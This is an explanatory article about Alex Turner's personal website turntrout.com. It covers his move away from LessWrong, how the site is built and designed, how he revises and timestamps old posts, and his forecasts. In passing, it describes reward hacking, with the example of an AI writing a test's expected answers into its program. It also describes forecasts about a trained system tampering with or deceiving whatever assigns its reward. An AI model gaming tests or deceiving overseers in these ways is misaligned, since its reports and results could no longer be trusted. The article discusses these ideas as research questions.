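# Turntrout.com: Alex Turner's personal website and its relation to LessWrong

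## Why Turner moved his writing from LessWrong to his own site

Turntrout.com, which Alex Turner calls The Pond, is his personal website. Turner is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He launched the site in November 2024 with revised copies of all 120 posts he had written for LessWrong, the public forum where he had mainly published his work. He told the forum's readers that he no longer wanted to be there, but he kept posting, and by the summer of 2026 he was arguing in its comment sections again.

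Turner wrote his PhD on power-seeking, the worry that a capable AI would find it useful to gain resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) mentions interning for several summers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group in Berkeley, and then doing a postdoc there. He later became a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and resigned in 2026 after Google signed a military AI contract that he had fought internally.

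Turner posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, and one of his best-known essays there is "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour came before a high score, or "reward". Turner argued that this training shapes how a system thinks but doesn't automatically make it want the reward. He soured on LessWrong partly because of how people there received that argument.

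### What an author gets from LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum about AI alignment and rationality, which is roughly the practice of thinking clearly and acting on it. Readers comment on posts and vote them up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can upvote a good argument while disagreeing with its conclusion. In late 2023, posts had no agreement vote. One user in an open feedback thread, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, thought that well-researched but controversial posts were sinking as a result.

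LessWrong mainly offers an author a ready audience, many of whom work on the same problems. How many people read a post depends on the front page, which ranks posts the way the link site Hacker News does. According to one participant in the thread, the first burst of attention depends mostly on the title and opening paragraphs, and a good post with a dull opening spreads slowly, by word of mouth. Moderators decide which posts are eligible for the front page.

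Turner did well under this system. When he complained about the forum in 2023, one user pointed out that his posts had received hundreds of upvotes. The user suggested that votes measure a community's opinion better than a few unpleasant exchanges do, because voting takes little effort and happens often.

### The reasons he gave

On November 17, 2024, Turner wrote in *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong. He said that the site and parts of the rationality community did not meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He gave no other reasons in the announcement, which he wanted to be a happy post, and left most of the detail for another time.

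A reader asked Turner why he would not be reading comments. He answered that LessWrong comments had been a source of "anxious and/or irritated rumination" for him, that he had mostly not commented that year for this reason, and that he would write more about it in another post. This answer explains more of what he did next than the four complaints do, because he did not open a comment section of his own. If he had only thought that people on LessWrong argued badly, he could have opened one with better rules.

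He does not seem to have written the promised post, but his fullest published criticism of the forum is in the 2023 feedback thread. He wrote there that he slightly dreaded logging on and did not expect to find much insight when he did. He saw groupthink, though less than a year or two before, and was highly confident that the project of thinking more clearly had been neglected. He thought that alignment theorists used words such as "pre-paradigmatic" to avoid having their ideas tested, and that hardly anyone would bet on their predictions about existential risk from AI. He had tried to arrange a bet himself, without success.

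Further down he explained why he no longer wanted to engage. Some people told him that experiments on present systems could not count against their theories, because those theories made no testable predictions until AI took off. When language models turned out to follow instructions sensibly, people told him that everyone important had expected this, though he could find almost nobody who had said so in advance. He also kept hearing that most people had already understood that reward is not the optimization target. Another user made this claim in the thread and cited his own December 2019 post as evidence. So in some cases where Turner felt the community was rewriting its past, it may in fact have held the view earlier and stated it less memorably.

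Turner discussed truth-seeking most fully in an exchange about whether comment threads ever change minds. He had written that people rehearse clever reasons for what they already believed. A researcher who had recently argued with him about deceptive alignment (the idea that an AI might behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later) replied that this was to be expected, since both of them had spent years on the subject and a short comment thread carries too little information to move either. Turner thought about this for about a year and then disagreed, around the time the new site launched. He wrote that in early 2022 he had thrown out his whole view of alignment within two weeks because of arguments by his fellow researcher Quintin Pope, most of them made in Google Docs comments. The insight about reward took him ten minutes while he was reading a paper, after four years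 of thinking the opposite. In 2023, when an experiment seemed to refute shard theory, his account of how values form in a learning system, he went for a walk and seriously considered that he had been wrong. It turned out that he had plotted the data incorrectly. He concluded that people in comment sections work hard to avoid appearing wrong and forget to seek the truth.

None of the three cases happened in a public thread, as Turner partly admits. They are decent evidence that a few written lines can overturn years of belief, but not that this happens in front of an audience. This fits quite well with his view that the forum made truth-seeking harder by making signs of social agreement prominent. A personal site without votes or comments removes those signs.

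There is less evidence about what lay behind "charity" and "community health". In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, in October 2023, Turner described a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation whose ideas have shaped much of the forum's thinking on AI. He said the conversation felt like bulldozing, killed his excitement for dealing with the people around MIRI and damaged his excitement for alignment theory. Soares later offered his condolences, including for not having told Turner about his own communication style beforehand, and Turner appreciated that. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turner wrote that victims of abusive conduct often suffer socially for speaking about it, that he had too after speaking about a different kind of bad experience, and that a community should offset this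 by supporting such reports. That comment was about effective altruism, a neighbouring movement, which he said he had no reason to think was worse than other areas. He has not publicly tied either episode to his departure.

In the longer announcement on his own site, Turner also criticized the loose analogies in the rationalist community's arguments about AI risk. For example, people argue from the way evolution "found" the human genome that it is difficult to give a trained system the right goals, and he asked what mechanism the two processes share. The shorter version on LessWrong left this passage out but linked to the full announcement.

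### The arrangement and its price

Turner announced that he would publish his writing on turntrout.com from then on and post a copy or link on LessWrong. He would not read or reply to comments on the forum, with a few planned exceptions, including the announcement itself. His own site would have no comments, but readers could email him, and he hoped to exchange ideas with them that way. They could follow new articles through a newsletter or a feed.

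Cross-posting lets Turner keep much of the forum's audience while hosting the definitive version on his own site, where he can control the design and keep revising old articles. In 2025, the essayist Gwern, whose site gwern.net inspired parts of Turner's, gave similar reasons for writing on his own site. Gwern wrote that writers with their own sites can fit the medium to each piece, and that the more they have invested in a site, the more reason they have to put everything on it. He said no feature LessWrong could add would bring him back to writing primarily there.

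The drawbacks mostly affect readers. Someone who finds a mistake in a cross-posted article can still comment on LessWrong, but under the announced rule Turner would not see it, and readers on turntrout.com find no comments beneath the article. An email may reach him, but nobody else learns of the objection unless he edits the text. Turner's one substitute for comments covers a single kind of error, which he accuses others of making. He offered $50 to anyone who finds an analogy on his site, made since July 2022, that no account of a shared mechanism could justify, and he promised to credit the finder publicly and say how he had changed his mind. If a justification exists but he left it out, the finder gets $10 and he edits the article.

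By moving away from LessWrong, Turner was giving up the kind of feedback he received in the announcement thread. Gwern wrote a long critique of the site's design and gave it four stars out of five. Other users found faults that Turner had missed, including a colour-mode switch that couldn't be returned to its automatic setting. About four months later, he reported in the thread that a new version addressed some of this feedback.

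### How LessWrong answered

Commenters were mostly kind about Turner's move. One, speaking for all the commenters, said he was sad to see Turner go and congratulated him on the site. Another was glad that the site existed "even if for unfortunate reasons". A third thanked him for continuing to cross-post. They wrote a lot about fonts and animation but hardly mentioned his four complaints, perhaps because he had given them little to dispute.

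The main argument had taken place a year earlier, in the 2023 thread. The moderator habryka offered to make concrete predictions and said he would be happy to bet, but he thought the request was harder to meet than it looked. He expected AI to look fine until it went catastrophically wrong, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had before it collapsed. Turner replied that a theory that allows anything to happen before the disaster loses credibility relative to one that makes precise predictions about the present. Habryka answered that their theories would probably make the same short-term predictions, so the results would not favour either. Turner disagreed, saying that his view of the risk grew out of his view of ordinary AI research and made detailed predictions all the time. They disagreed about whether anything observable today can distinguish their theories, and a change in forum etiquette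 would not have settled that. One user similarly told Turner that the breakdown between an old guard and a new one came from the difficulty of the subject and from polarisation, not from the venue.

Other writers in the thread shared some of his unease. One had stopped posting his strangest ideas because he expected the reception to depress him. When someone asked for an example, he cited a reply to one of his posts that had earned 29 karma. Readers then disagreed about whether the reply objected to an unwelcome idea or to a bad style of argument. Some users were happy with the forum, including one who called it his favourite website and was grateful for an "epistemically sane environment".

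The subject came up again in 2025 in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, where sunwillrise counted Turner among a dozen or so well-known authors who had drifted away and borrowed his phrase about clear thinking falling by the wayside. The moderator Ben Pace answered that most people do not keep up a blog for ten years, so any explanation has to do better than that baseline. Gwern went further and said he would be suspicious of a writer who was still producing as much for LessWrong in 2025 as in 2015. Both points are sensible about authors in general, but they fit Turner less well because he kept writing, moved his articles elsewhere, and said that the forum was a reason.

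### What he did in practice

In mid-2025 sunwillrise could still write that Turner mostly spent his time away from LessWrong. A year later this was no longer quite true.

In July 2026 Turner cross-posted his full resignation essay to LessWrong. He added a preface about his most cherished memories of the community and recommended reading the essay on his own site, where the typography works better. When commenters discussed the news that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had left the company, Turner welcomed it and updated both copies of the essay. One user suggested that Google might be signing government contracts intending to comply badly. Turner replied that the contract left little room for this and went through Google's leaders one by one, asking which of them would want to do it. He also posted a forecast he had made on January 1 about whether he would leave Google DeepMind that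 year.

A moderator put the essay on the front page and added a note explaining why he found it a slightly borderline case. The main test for the front page is whether a post will still matter in some years, and he thought this one would. But he saw the essay as both a detailed account of how decisions were made inside a company and a social move, a call to hold Google DeepMind's conduct against the company. He wrote that posts making such calls are allowed, but he did not want newcomers to form their idea of LessWrong mainly from them, so this counted slightly against the essay. He stressed that there was no hard rule and that other moderators might judge differently. The decision mattered little in practice because the moderators were behind on their work and it mostly affected later recommendations. One user replied that leaving the essay off the front page would have been an outrage.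 The user then withdrew that word as too strong, but still argued that Turner would have had to censor himself to leave his opinions out, and that his reasoning would have been harder to follow.

Turner's resignation essay could count as one of the "planned exceptions", but his other LessWrong activity that summer is harder to count as one. On September 27, 2026, his profile still opened by saying that he did not use LessWrong much anymore. Below that were many recent replies about AI containment, his tool for filtering hidden text out of what AI agents read, and whether recent systems seek reward after all. On the last subject, he had posted a short admission on LessWrong that he had been partly wrong in 2022. He explained that he had a full article in draft but wanted to publish something in the meantime. He then defended the rest of his 2022 position against several critics, telling one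 of them to read the actual piece.

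## How the site is built and designed

Although Turner may be arguing on LessWrong again, he wants people to read his articles on turntrout.com. He worked on the site for months before announcing it, and by then he had made more than 2,220 commits (sets of changes recorded in the version-control program Git). In 2026 the total was 6,122. He launched the site with three new posts, including "The design of this website", which explains how he made it. Gwern, who has been refining his own site for years, said the post covered far more than he would have expected.

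### From text file to web page

Turntrout.com is a static site, meaning its pages exist as finished files before anyone visits. The site has no votes or comments to keep up to date, so every reader can get the same file.

An article begins as a Markdown file, which is plain text with a few formatting marks, such as asterisks around a phrase to make it italic. Turner runs the file through his own version of Quartz, an open-source program that converts Markdown into websites. Quartz reads the text into a tree, in which the article contains paragraphs and a paragraph may contain a link or an italic phrase. It converts this into a second tree made of HTML elements, the parts of a web page, and then writes the page to a file. Add-ons can change the article at each stage, and Turner has written his own. He called some of them "text transformers", but they are unrelated to the transformer neural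 networks behind language models.

Quartz came with previews for internal links. When a reader on a desktop computer hovers over a link to another page of the site, that page appears in a small window.

Much of what Turner added concerns punctuation. Keyboards use the same key for opening and closing quotation marks, and people type hyphens for dashes and minus signs. Turner's code replaces these with the intended characters. It also replaces the x in "5x5" with a multiplication sign. He improved this code on and off over several months and later released it as a package called punctilio, which he describes in *Punctilio for meticulous typography*, a page about his open-source work.

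Formatting makes punctuation hard to correct because it splits a sentence into pieces. Suppose a quotation opens inside an italic phrase and closes after it. In the HTML tree, the italic words and the words after them are separate pieces of text, each with one quotation mark. A program that handles the pieces one at a time cannot determine whether the second mark opens or closes a quotation. Joining the pieces into one string solves this problem but loses the position where the italics ended. Punctilio therefore joins the pieces with a marker at each join, made of two characters that the Unicode standard reserves for private use. Turner wrote every search pattern to skip over the marker and leave it in place. After correcting the punctuation, the program splits the string at the markers and returns each piece to its element.

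Turner compared punctilio with five other packages on 151 test cases. It passed 150, and the runner-up, tipograph, passed 89. He wrote the benchmark himself, and it may include cases the other packages weren't designed to handle, so the results probably overstate punctilio's advantage. He tried to make the comparison fair by ignoring differences of style, such as British and American spacing around dashes. Punctilio's one failure involves phrases like "'99 but 5' clearance", where it doesn't identify the first mark as an apostrophe and so doesn't treat the second as the sign for feet. Getting this right would take some understanding of the sentence. For similar reasons, Turner left a few conversions off by default, including the one that turns "20 C" into a temperature.

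A font file holds far more characters than one site uses, so a program called subfont removes the unused ones to make pages load faster. It must first find which characters appear in which font. The original version traced every page from scratch, which took almost two hours each time Turner published the site. He made a version that groups pages with the same styling, traces one page from each group in full, and only extracts the text from the others. This cut the number of full traces from 382 to 5.

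Turner had left more than 500 images without alt text, the written description that screen readers read to blind users. Most were technical, such as graphs of experiments and hand-drawn comics about alignment, so a useful description had to convey what the image was meant to explain. He wrote a tool, alt-text-llm, that finds images that lack alt text and has an AI model draft descriptions based on the surrounding text. It then shows him each draft beside its image for him to approve or edit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced over 550 suggestions for about $12.50.

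The finished files then go to a web host, presumably the internet company Cloudflare, because the site has a second address on the domain Cloudflare uses for hosting static sites.

### Type and decoration

On a desktop screen, where Turner thinks the site looks best, the article sits in the middle column. The menu is on the left under a picture of a pond, and the table of contents is on the right. The text is in EB Garamond, an open-source font in the style of sixteenth-century books. Turner got the idea from ReadTheSequences.com, which presents the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that gave rise to LessWrong, the community Turner was leaving when he made the new site.

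Articles open with a dropcap, a large decorated first letter several lines tall, which Turner says reminds many people of gwern.net. He credits Gwern's site with inspiring the dropcaps, the small icons beside links, the link checker, and the timestamping of his edits. Other similarities are coincidences, he says, including the previews, which came with Quartz. He attributes most of the design to his own taste. His PhD thesis already used Garamond and small capitals, which are capitals about the height of lowercase letters. On the site he uses small capitals for acronyms, as typographers often do to keep a word like NASA from standing out as a block.

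The two sites share parts but differ in their approach to design. In *Design Of This Website*, Gwern lists "aesthetically-pleasing minimalism" first among his four principles, while Turner paid $270.94 for a pixel-art animation of a trout jumping in front of a castle as a goose floats by, including a bit extra to have the goose honk twice.

### Automated checks

One change to the shared code can alter every page, and it is impractical to reread hundreds of articles after each commit, so Turner relies on programs to look for damage. A link checker reports broken links, and linters flag known mistakes in the code without running it. Turner wrote one of the linter rules after a bug of his own. He had used a style sheet variable without the special marking it needed in that position, so browsers received the variable's name instead of its value. His rule finds and repairs this mistake, and he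 contributed it to stylelint-scss, a public set of such rules.

Turner also reports that his tests run every line of the Python code and reach 100% branch coverage of the TypeScript code, meaning that they test both outcomes of every decision in it. This is a high standard, but it only shows that the tests ran the code, so a page could pass them and still look wrong.

Turner checks the site's appearance with hundreds of visual regression tests. A program takes screenshots of a page before and after a change, compares them, and reports any difference. Turner then decides whether the difference was intended. A page containing many kinds of formatting is useful for these tests. Koenrane.xyz, a personal site also built on a modified Quartz, has one with lists inside block quotations, lists nested several levels deep, headings and boxed notes. Gwern suggested that Turner also save and compare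 copies of the HTML, which Gwern had started doing a few months earlier and found easy to set up. Comparing the HTML can catch an image that has lost its alt text, which a screenshot wouldn't show, but screenshots are still needed to catch visual faults such as overlapping letters.

### Gwern's critique and version 1.1

Gwern gave the site four stars in a critique under Turner's announcement. He called it the best new personal website he had seen in a while and said he looked forward to adding the fifth star once Turner had tidied it up.

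His main complaint was clutter. He argued that a page can have many marks that mean something, such as link icons, or a lot of decoration, but not both on one screen. At the top of the design article he counted eight squashed, slashed zeros competing with logos, switches, sweeping capitals, screenshots and several styles of type. An underline in the publication date drew the eye to the "st" of "31st", although underlining otherwise meant a link. Another commenter found the pages "noisy" and said that all the fonts and superscripts made it harder to focus on reading.

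Turner announced version 1.1 about 1,300 commits after launch. The update mostly removed decoration around the articles, including the sidebar icons and most underlines outside the main text, such as the one in the date. Turner also took the site's name out of italics, adjusted the weight of the type, straightened the margins and added more white space. He admitted that the site was "still somewhat busy".

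Turner conceded less on the typography of the text. He said he didn't mind the slashed zeros and would reconsider if more people complained; one user told him the zeros were correct. He kept the small capitals because he enjoyed them too much. Gwern made a good argument against them, which Turner didn't dispute. Gwern had once set acronyms in small capitals and found that people see them so rarely that a small "NASA" now stands out more than an ordinary one, which defeats the purpose. He includes automatic small capitals in his *Design Graveyard*, a page of post-mortems on design experiments.

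Automatic dark mode is also in the graveyard. Phones and computers have a dark mode setting that websites can follow. When Gwern's site followed it, readers complained that the site was dark in the daytime, apparently because they had forgotten turning the setting on or had never understood it. A switch on the page solved that problem, but Turner's switch had only two positions, light and dark. Gwern wanted a third that follows the device, because many people read on their phones at night and expect pages to darken automatically.

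Turner added the automatic setting in version 1.1, and users found new problems with it. It could show the same sun as light mode, it was the only setting with a label, and the label looked like a link. One user recommended the half-black, half-white circle that many sites use. Turner kept his icons, replying that such a circle above the pond would lack the charm of a sun or moon, though he said he was open to argument. He accepted the points about the label and mocked up a new version in italics, after trying small capitals and finding them distracting.

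The pond animation took longer to fix. Gwern said it moved just enough to bother him from the corner of his eye and was too small for anyone to make out the detail. Turner agreed that it was distracting, but he didn't fix it in version 1.1 because it was a GIF, which a page can't pause and resume. Gwern replied that readers should discover animation for themselves, and suggested that the pond at least stop after a few cycles. Turner then replaced the GIF with a video that plays only while the pointer rests on it. He also kept the video loaded as the reader moves between pages, so it stays on the same frame. The light and dark switch is just above the pond, and he expected people to find the animation by accident while wondering what "auto" meant.

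Gwern did not know the site had link previews until his browser's list of network traffic showed pages loading as he moved the pointer over links. He had not seen the previews because Turner's code showed them only in windows at least 1580 pixels wide, and Gwern's large monitor was in portrait orientation. Turner lowered the minimum width to 1305 pixels. He also fixed two other problems Gwern had raised, making the table of contents open by default on phones and correcting the uneven indentation of lists.

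Many of Gwern's other suggestions were for more decoration that stayed hidden until a reader went looking for it. He imagined coloured dropcaps that light up under the pointer, a fish in the footer that flips around the pointer, a different colour for each subject, and a pond that turns to night in dark mode. He also warned that paying $270 a picture would slowly stop Turner from having playful ideas, and recommended generating the art with AI. Turner wanted to offer readings of his articles in an AI copy of his voice, but Gwern doubted that anyone would listen to them.

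Turner thought version 1.1 of the site was much calmer but still too elaborate. He asks himself whether he wants to look at a feature for the next twenty years, and he treats every addition as an experiment so that removing it doesn't feel like a waste. He also tests everything, which helps him catch broken features but doesn't help him decide which decorative ones to remove.

### Copies, tools and repairs

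Turner publishes the site's code under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy and adapt it if they give credit and release their own version on the same terms. Running the site on another computer takes only a few commands.

At least one other person seems to have built a site from Turner's code. The design page of Koenrane.xyz describes a modified version of Quartz hosted on Cloudflare, with link previews, dropcaps, small capitals and icons in the text, all in monochrome. The page credits Gwern and doesn't mention Turner, but a copy of Turner's launch announcement is still online at the site's Cloudflare address, which is hard to explain unless the owner started from his code. The credit that the licence requires may be elsewhere, such as in the code.

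Other sites have borrowed only ideas. vale.rocks' *The design of this site* lists The Pond, after gwern.net and LessWrong, as an inspiration for its print-like typography. Gwern included the announcement and the design article in his *‘dropcaps (typography)’ tag*, a collection of links on the subject.

The separate tools are probably easier to reuse than the whole site, since a person can install punctilio or alt-text-llm without adopting the site's design. Turner has also released his version of subfont and a template for projects that use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Projects that adopt the template automatically receive later improvements. He used Claude for some of this work. Claude has made the most commits to punctilio because it moved his existing code into the new package and added features, but Turner wrote the core search patterns himself.

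Some of Turner's fixes have gone into software that many other sites use. He draws diagrams with Mermaid, a program that makes them from written descriptions. An accessibility checker found that several diagrams on one page could share the same internal names. An arrow in the third diagram might then refer to an arrowhead in the first, and arrowheads would vanish or clicks would land on the wrong diagram. People had been reporting the problem since 2020. In February 2026 Turner had Claude Code work on it, and their fix adds each diagram's identifier to the start of every name inside it. He also proposed changes to KaTeX, which displays mathematical formulas on web pages. One lets keyboard users scroll through long formulas, and another removes unused labels from the HTML, making the output about 15% smaller.

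## How old posts are revised and their history kept open

Most of what Turner put on the new site in November 2024 was old. He had been writing since 2018, and he described his LessWrong posts as "imported and remastered". Some defend views about AI that he has since given up. He seems mostly to have left those arguments in place, tidied the wording, and added notes where he now disagrees.

### What remastering involved

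Much of the revision work applied to every post at once. When the site's software builds a page, it gives old posts the same look as new articles without changing their text files. A change to the shared code can therefore alter how an old post looks without appearing in that post's edit history.

LessWrong lets authors group posts into sequences, and Turner rebuilt his by hand as lists on a single page. He kept the original descriptions and sometimes added a newer comment. For example, he kept the posts on the mathematics of power-seeking available, but warns beside the sequence that many of them wrongly treat reward functions as specifying goals.

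### One essay in two versions

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is a good one to compare because people still argue about what he claimed. His main example is an AI that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI is probably thinking about trash at the time, so Turner expected it to end up caring about trash rather than the reward button.

Most paragraphs are nearly identical in the two copies. On his own site, Turner moved the thanks to Quintin Pope further down, so the essay opens by defining its key term, "reward optimizer", as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He put some of his conclusions in boxes, cut two promises to say more in later essays, and replaced "in my ontology" with "the way I see it". He also added a footnote saying that he expects to draw similar conclusions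 about systems that plan with a model of their environment, but thinks this probably depends on how much of their computation is search at the moment of acting.

The most important addition is a correction from 2025. In the original, Turner imagined someone asking why an AI wouldn't think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and then have that thought strengthened. He replied by asking why the AI wouldn't come to care about blue walls if the room happened to be blue. He has left this answer in place, but admits below it that he had not understood what language models bring to reinforcement learning. These models have already been trained on a great deal of text, some of it about reward, so they can have thoughts about reward from the start, and training on human feedback may well strengthen them.

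Other changes have no note beside them. In the LessWrong copy, Turner concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all", but on his site he concludes only that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI", which is much easier to defend. He made another claim stronger. He had written that reinforcing thoughts about reward was "a path" to caring about reward for its own sake, and he now writes that such updates "will eventually lead" there. He also softened a 2022 edit note, in which he had withdrawn a statement about how reward works because it was "not true in general".

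The unmarked changes matter a little because Turner later wrote an article defending the essay. Many readers thought that "reward hacking" had refuted it. Turner replied that the term usually refers to an AI finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a test into a program, whereas he had been writing about an AI that wants the reward signal itself. He had nearly made the same mistake, drafting a post that conceded the point before he remembered what the essay was about. But when he sets out what he claimed in the essay, he quotes the weaker sentence from his site, not the stronger one that people had read on LessWrong. His defence probably still holds, since it rests mainly on another claim whose wording he hasn't changed, but the changed sentence matters to a reader trying to work out who misremembered what.

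### The edit history

Every post on the site shows when Turner published it and when he last updated it. The update date links to the article's file on GitHub, where he keeps the site's code and text. The file's commits show which lines he removed and added each time, so they are the first place to look for when the phrase "at all" was removed.

A reader might not find a revision in a post's history, because the history begins when Turner first committed the file and omits any changes he made before then. The reader would then have to compare the article with the forum's copy. That is possible for *Reward is not the optimization target* because the forum text has been stable. The essay is also on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, and its wording there in December 2024 matched the LessWrong copy of August 2026.

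Readers also can't tell from an update date whether Turner fixed a comma or changed his mind. Most people who read an article in 2024 won't go back to check for changes, so the history mainly helps those who already suspect one.

The owner of a Git project can also rewrite its history and replace the public version. Other people can guard against this by keeping copies, but the command that Turner gives in *Punctilio for meticulous typography* for running the site on another computer downloads only the latest commit. To get the full history, they have to leave out the option "--depth 1". Turner himself guards against quiet rewriting by timestamping his commits.

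### How the timestamps work

The timestamps depend on hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and constructing another file to match a given hash is impractical.

Git computes a hash for every commit from three ingredients:

cₙ = H(sₙ, cₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Here H is the hash function, cₙ is the hash of the nth commit, sₙ is the hash of the snapshot of all the project's files, and mₙ is the commit's remaining information, such as the author, date and message. Because each hash depends on the one before it, changing a word in the tenth commit changes the hash of that commit and of every later one.

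On its own, this wouldn't stop Turner from changing the word, recomputing all the hashes and giving the new commits the old dates. He therefore uses OpenTimestamps to record each commit's hash by way of the Bitcoin blockchain, the public ledger of Bitcoin transactions. The service collects hashes from many users, joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, called the Merkle root, is left. Only the root goes into a Bitcoin transaction. According to the *opentimestamps announcement*, the service can be free because one transaction can cover an unlimited number of timestamps.

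The user keeps a small proof file with the neighbouring hashes needed to compute the root from their own hash. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so even if one transaction covered a million people's hashes, the proof would need only about 20 hashes.

To check a timestamp, a reader computes the commit's hash, combines it with the hashes in the proof, and checks whether the result matches the root in the Bitcoin block. If it does, the hashed data existed by the block's date, as *Using Open Timestamps with Git* explains. Turner can't backdate the timestamp, because computers worldwide hold copies of the blockchain and changing an old block would mean redoing the computation behind every block since.

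Suppose that in 2026 Turner rewrote a commit from 2024 to remove an embarrassing claim. He could still date it 2024, but the new hash could only get into a block from 2026, and a reader who checked would notice the gap between the dates. The blockchain holds no text, so the reader could recover the claim only if someone had kept the old commit.

A timestamp shows only that a text existed by a certain date. It can't show that a post Turner imported in 2024 was written in 2018, and he acknowledges that he can't prove he wrote anything before the first commit containing it. The best evidence of when he wrote his early posts is still on LessWrong, which has the original dates and comments from people who read them at the time.

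Strictly, the timestamps show only that Turner's commits existed by a certain date, though he also describes them as assurance that he had *published* the commits by then. A person could timestamp two opposite predictions in private and later reveal the one that came true. Turner's public repository makes this harder, but only if somebody saw the prediction there before the outcome.

### Mistakes, forecasts and a bounty

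Turner also keeps a page of his mistakes, modelled on one by the blogger Scott Alexander. It has three entries, and he says the list is short because he is still filling it in.

The first mistake Turner lists is that he spent thousands of hours proving theorems about reinforcement learning before he realised that reward is not the optimization target. This is a fairly comfortable mistake to admit, since it means only that he had not yet reached the view he argues for in his best-known essay. He doesn't list his later admission about language models, though he has made it in the essay, in the article defending it and on LessWrong.

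The second concerns the 2024 US presidential election. Before the polls closed, Turner became 80% confident that Harris would win, partly because turnout was high and he believed high turnout helped Democrats. While looking for a source, he found a chart of elections since 1948 that showed hardly any such correlation. He decided he should have relied more on ordinary polling and read a wider range of news.

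The third entry, from January 2025, is the most candid. Turner had worked on steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. He expected a truthfulness vector to make models more truthful in general. On the first version of Google's Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. On the second version, ordinary written prompts worked much better than before, the vectors couldn't beat them, and the project ended. Turner noticed himself looking for excuses. He asked himself what hurt most, realized it was losing a bet, and made himself say that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right. He counts the result as slight evidence against shard theory.

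Turner embeds forecasts from Fatebook, a website where people record and revise probabilities, so readers can see how his estimates have changed. Two of these forecasts, in the article defending the reward essay, are about whether reinforcement learning will unintentionally produce a reward optimizer. For the first to come true, a published result must show a system choosing reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, and the system must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. The second forecast adds a test of whether the system merely learned from its training text that AIs are supposed to want reward. One way to pass is to get the same result from a model that was never trained on text about AI.

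These conditions are unusually careful, but the one about influencing the signal is narrower than Turner's own definition. He would count a system as a reward optimizer if it reliably chose reward over the task, even without tampering or deceiving anyone. The forecast would still resolve as "no" in that case, so a "no" wouldn't fully vindicate him.

Neither forecast has yet come true. His January forecast about leaving Google DeepMind did get an answer, but he posted it only after resigning.

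The $50 bounty for unsupported analogies covers only those Turner has made since July 7, 2022, when he published an essay arguing that human values are inaccessible to the genome. This excludes most of his work on power-seeking. As an example of a good analogy, he gives a weight on a spring and an electrical circuit. The position *x* of the weight and the charge *q* in the circuit obey equations of the same form:

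m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0

Mass corresponds to inductance (L), friction to resistance (R), and the spring's stiffness to the inverse of capacitance (1/C). With the right values, someone can measure the circuit to predict how the spring will move. Few analogies about minds are nearly this exact, and Turner's is not. In the reward essay, he reasons from a person eating pizza to an AI in training because humans are "probably" reinforcement learners in the appropriate ways. A reader seeking a bounty might at least be able to request the smaller $10 prize for this.

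The announcement lists no winners yet. That is weak evidence of how good Turner's analogies are, because he judges the claims himself and showing that no justification could exist takes some work.

### Keeping two copies in step

When Turner corrects an imported post, he has to decide whether to correct the forum's copy too. He used to do so for the reward essay, and the LessWrong copy has his dated notes from 2022 and 2023. But as of August 2026, that copy had neither the 2025 correction nor a link to the revised version, so people who arrive from one of the many later posts that cite it will read its argument without learning that he has dropped it.

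Turner revised *Why I left Google DeepMind* more carefully. He had criticised Jeff Dean for staying at Google despite pledging in 2018 never to support killer robots. When Dean left, Turner said he would update both copies of the post, and on August 5, 2026 he added a dated note near the top of the LessWrong copy. He wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information tied the departure to the military contract. The news report he quoted attributed it instead to the fun and freedom of starting a company. Turner left his original sentence about Dean remaining at Google above the note, so readers can see both the accusation and what happened afterwards.

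This correction was more urgent than the one about language models because the essay was only weeks old and the outdated sentence damaged a named person's reputation. It also involved only one paragraph of one article. Making the same kind of correction to 120 posts, each with its own small revisions, would be tedious, and Turner had moved to his own site partly to get away from the forum.

There is also a case for leaving the old copies alone. The reward essay has 89 comments on the Alignment Forum, including a long one from a reader who agreed with part of it but doubted Turner's predictions of how trained systems would depart from maximising reward. If he replaced the essay's text, some commenters would appear to be objecting to things he never wrote. He could avoid this by adding a dated line at the top of each forum copy with a link to the maintained version. The preface to his resignation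 essay already has such a link.

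## What the site contains

Turner launched the site with his old LessWrong posts and has since added research articles, a page about his open-source tools and the essay on his resignation. The site's contents include a post about reward, notes on linear algebra, reports on a maze-solving AI and a complaint about how numbers are written in English.

### How Turner arranges the posts

The posts page opens with five favourites that Turner has pinned, including "The shard theory of human values", a look back at his PhD, "English writes numbers backwards" and "Bruce Wayne and the cost of inaction".

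Further down, the site groups 66 posts into six sequences. The longest has 20 posts and begins in 2018, when Turner had become convinced that somebody needed to solve AI alignment but remembered little formal mathematics. He read textbooks on analysis, statistics and reinforcement learning, and wrote up what he learned from each. Later posts cover Euclid and a manga guide to physiology. In the 15 posts of "Reframing Impact", which he also illustrated, Turner moves from the question of why some events seem like a big deal to a method for training AI. The other four sequences cover power-seeking, shard theory, the maze experiments and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

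All six sequences come from Turner's LessWrong years. Readers can also browse by tag or open a random post from the menu. Each article lists similar posts and the pages that link to it.

### What he thinks of his older research

Turner published a summary of his research in October 2024 and updated it in March 2026. It is in chronological order and includes his short judgement of most of the older research areas.

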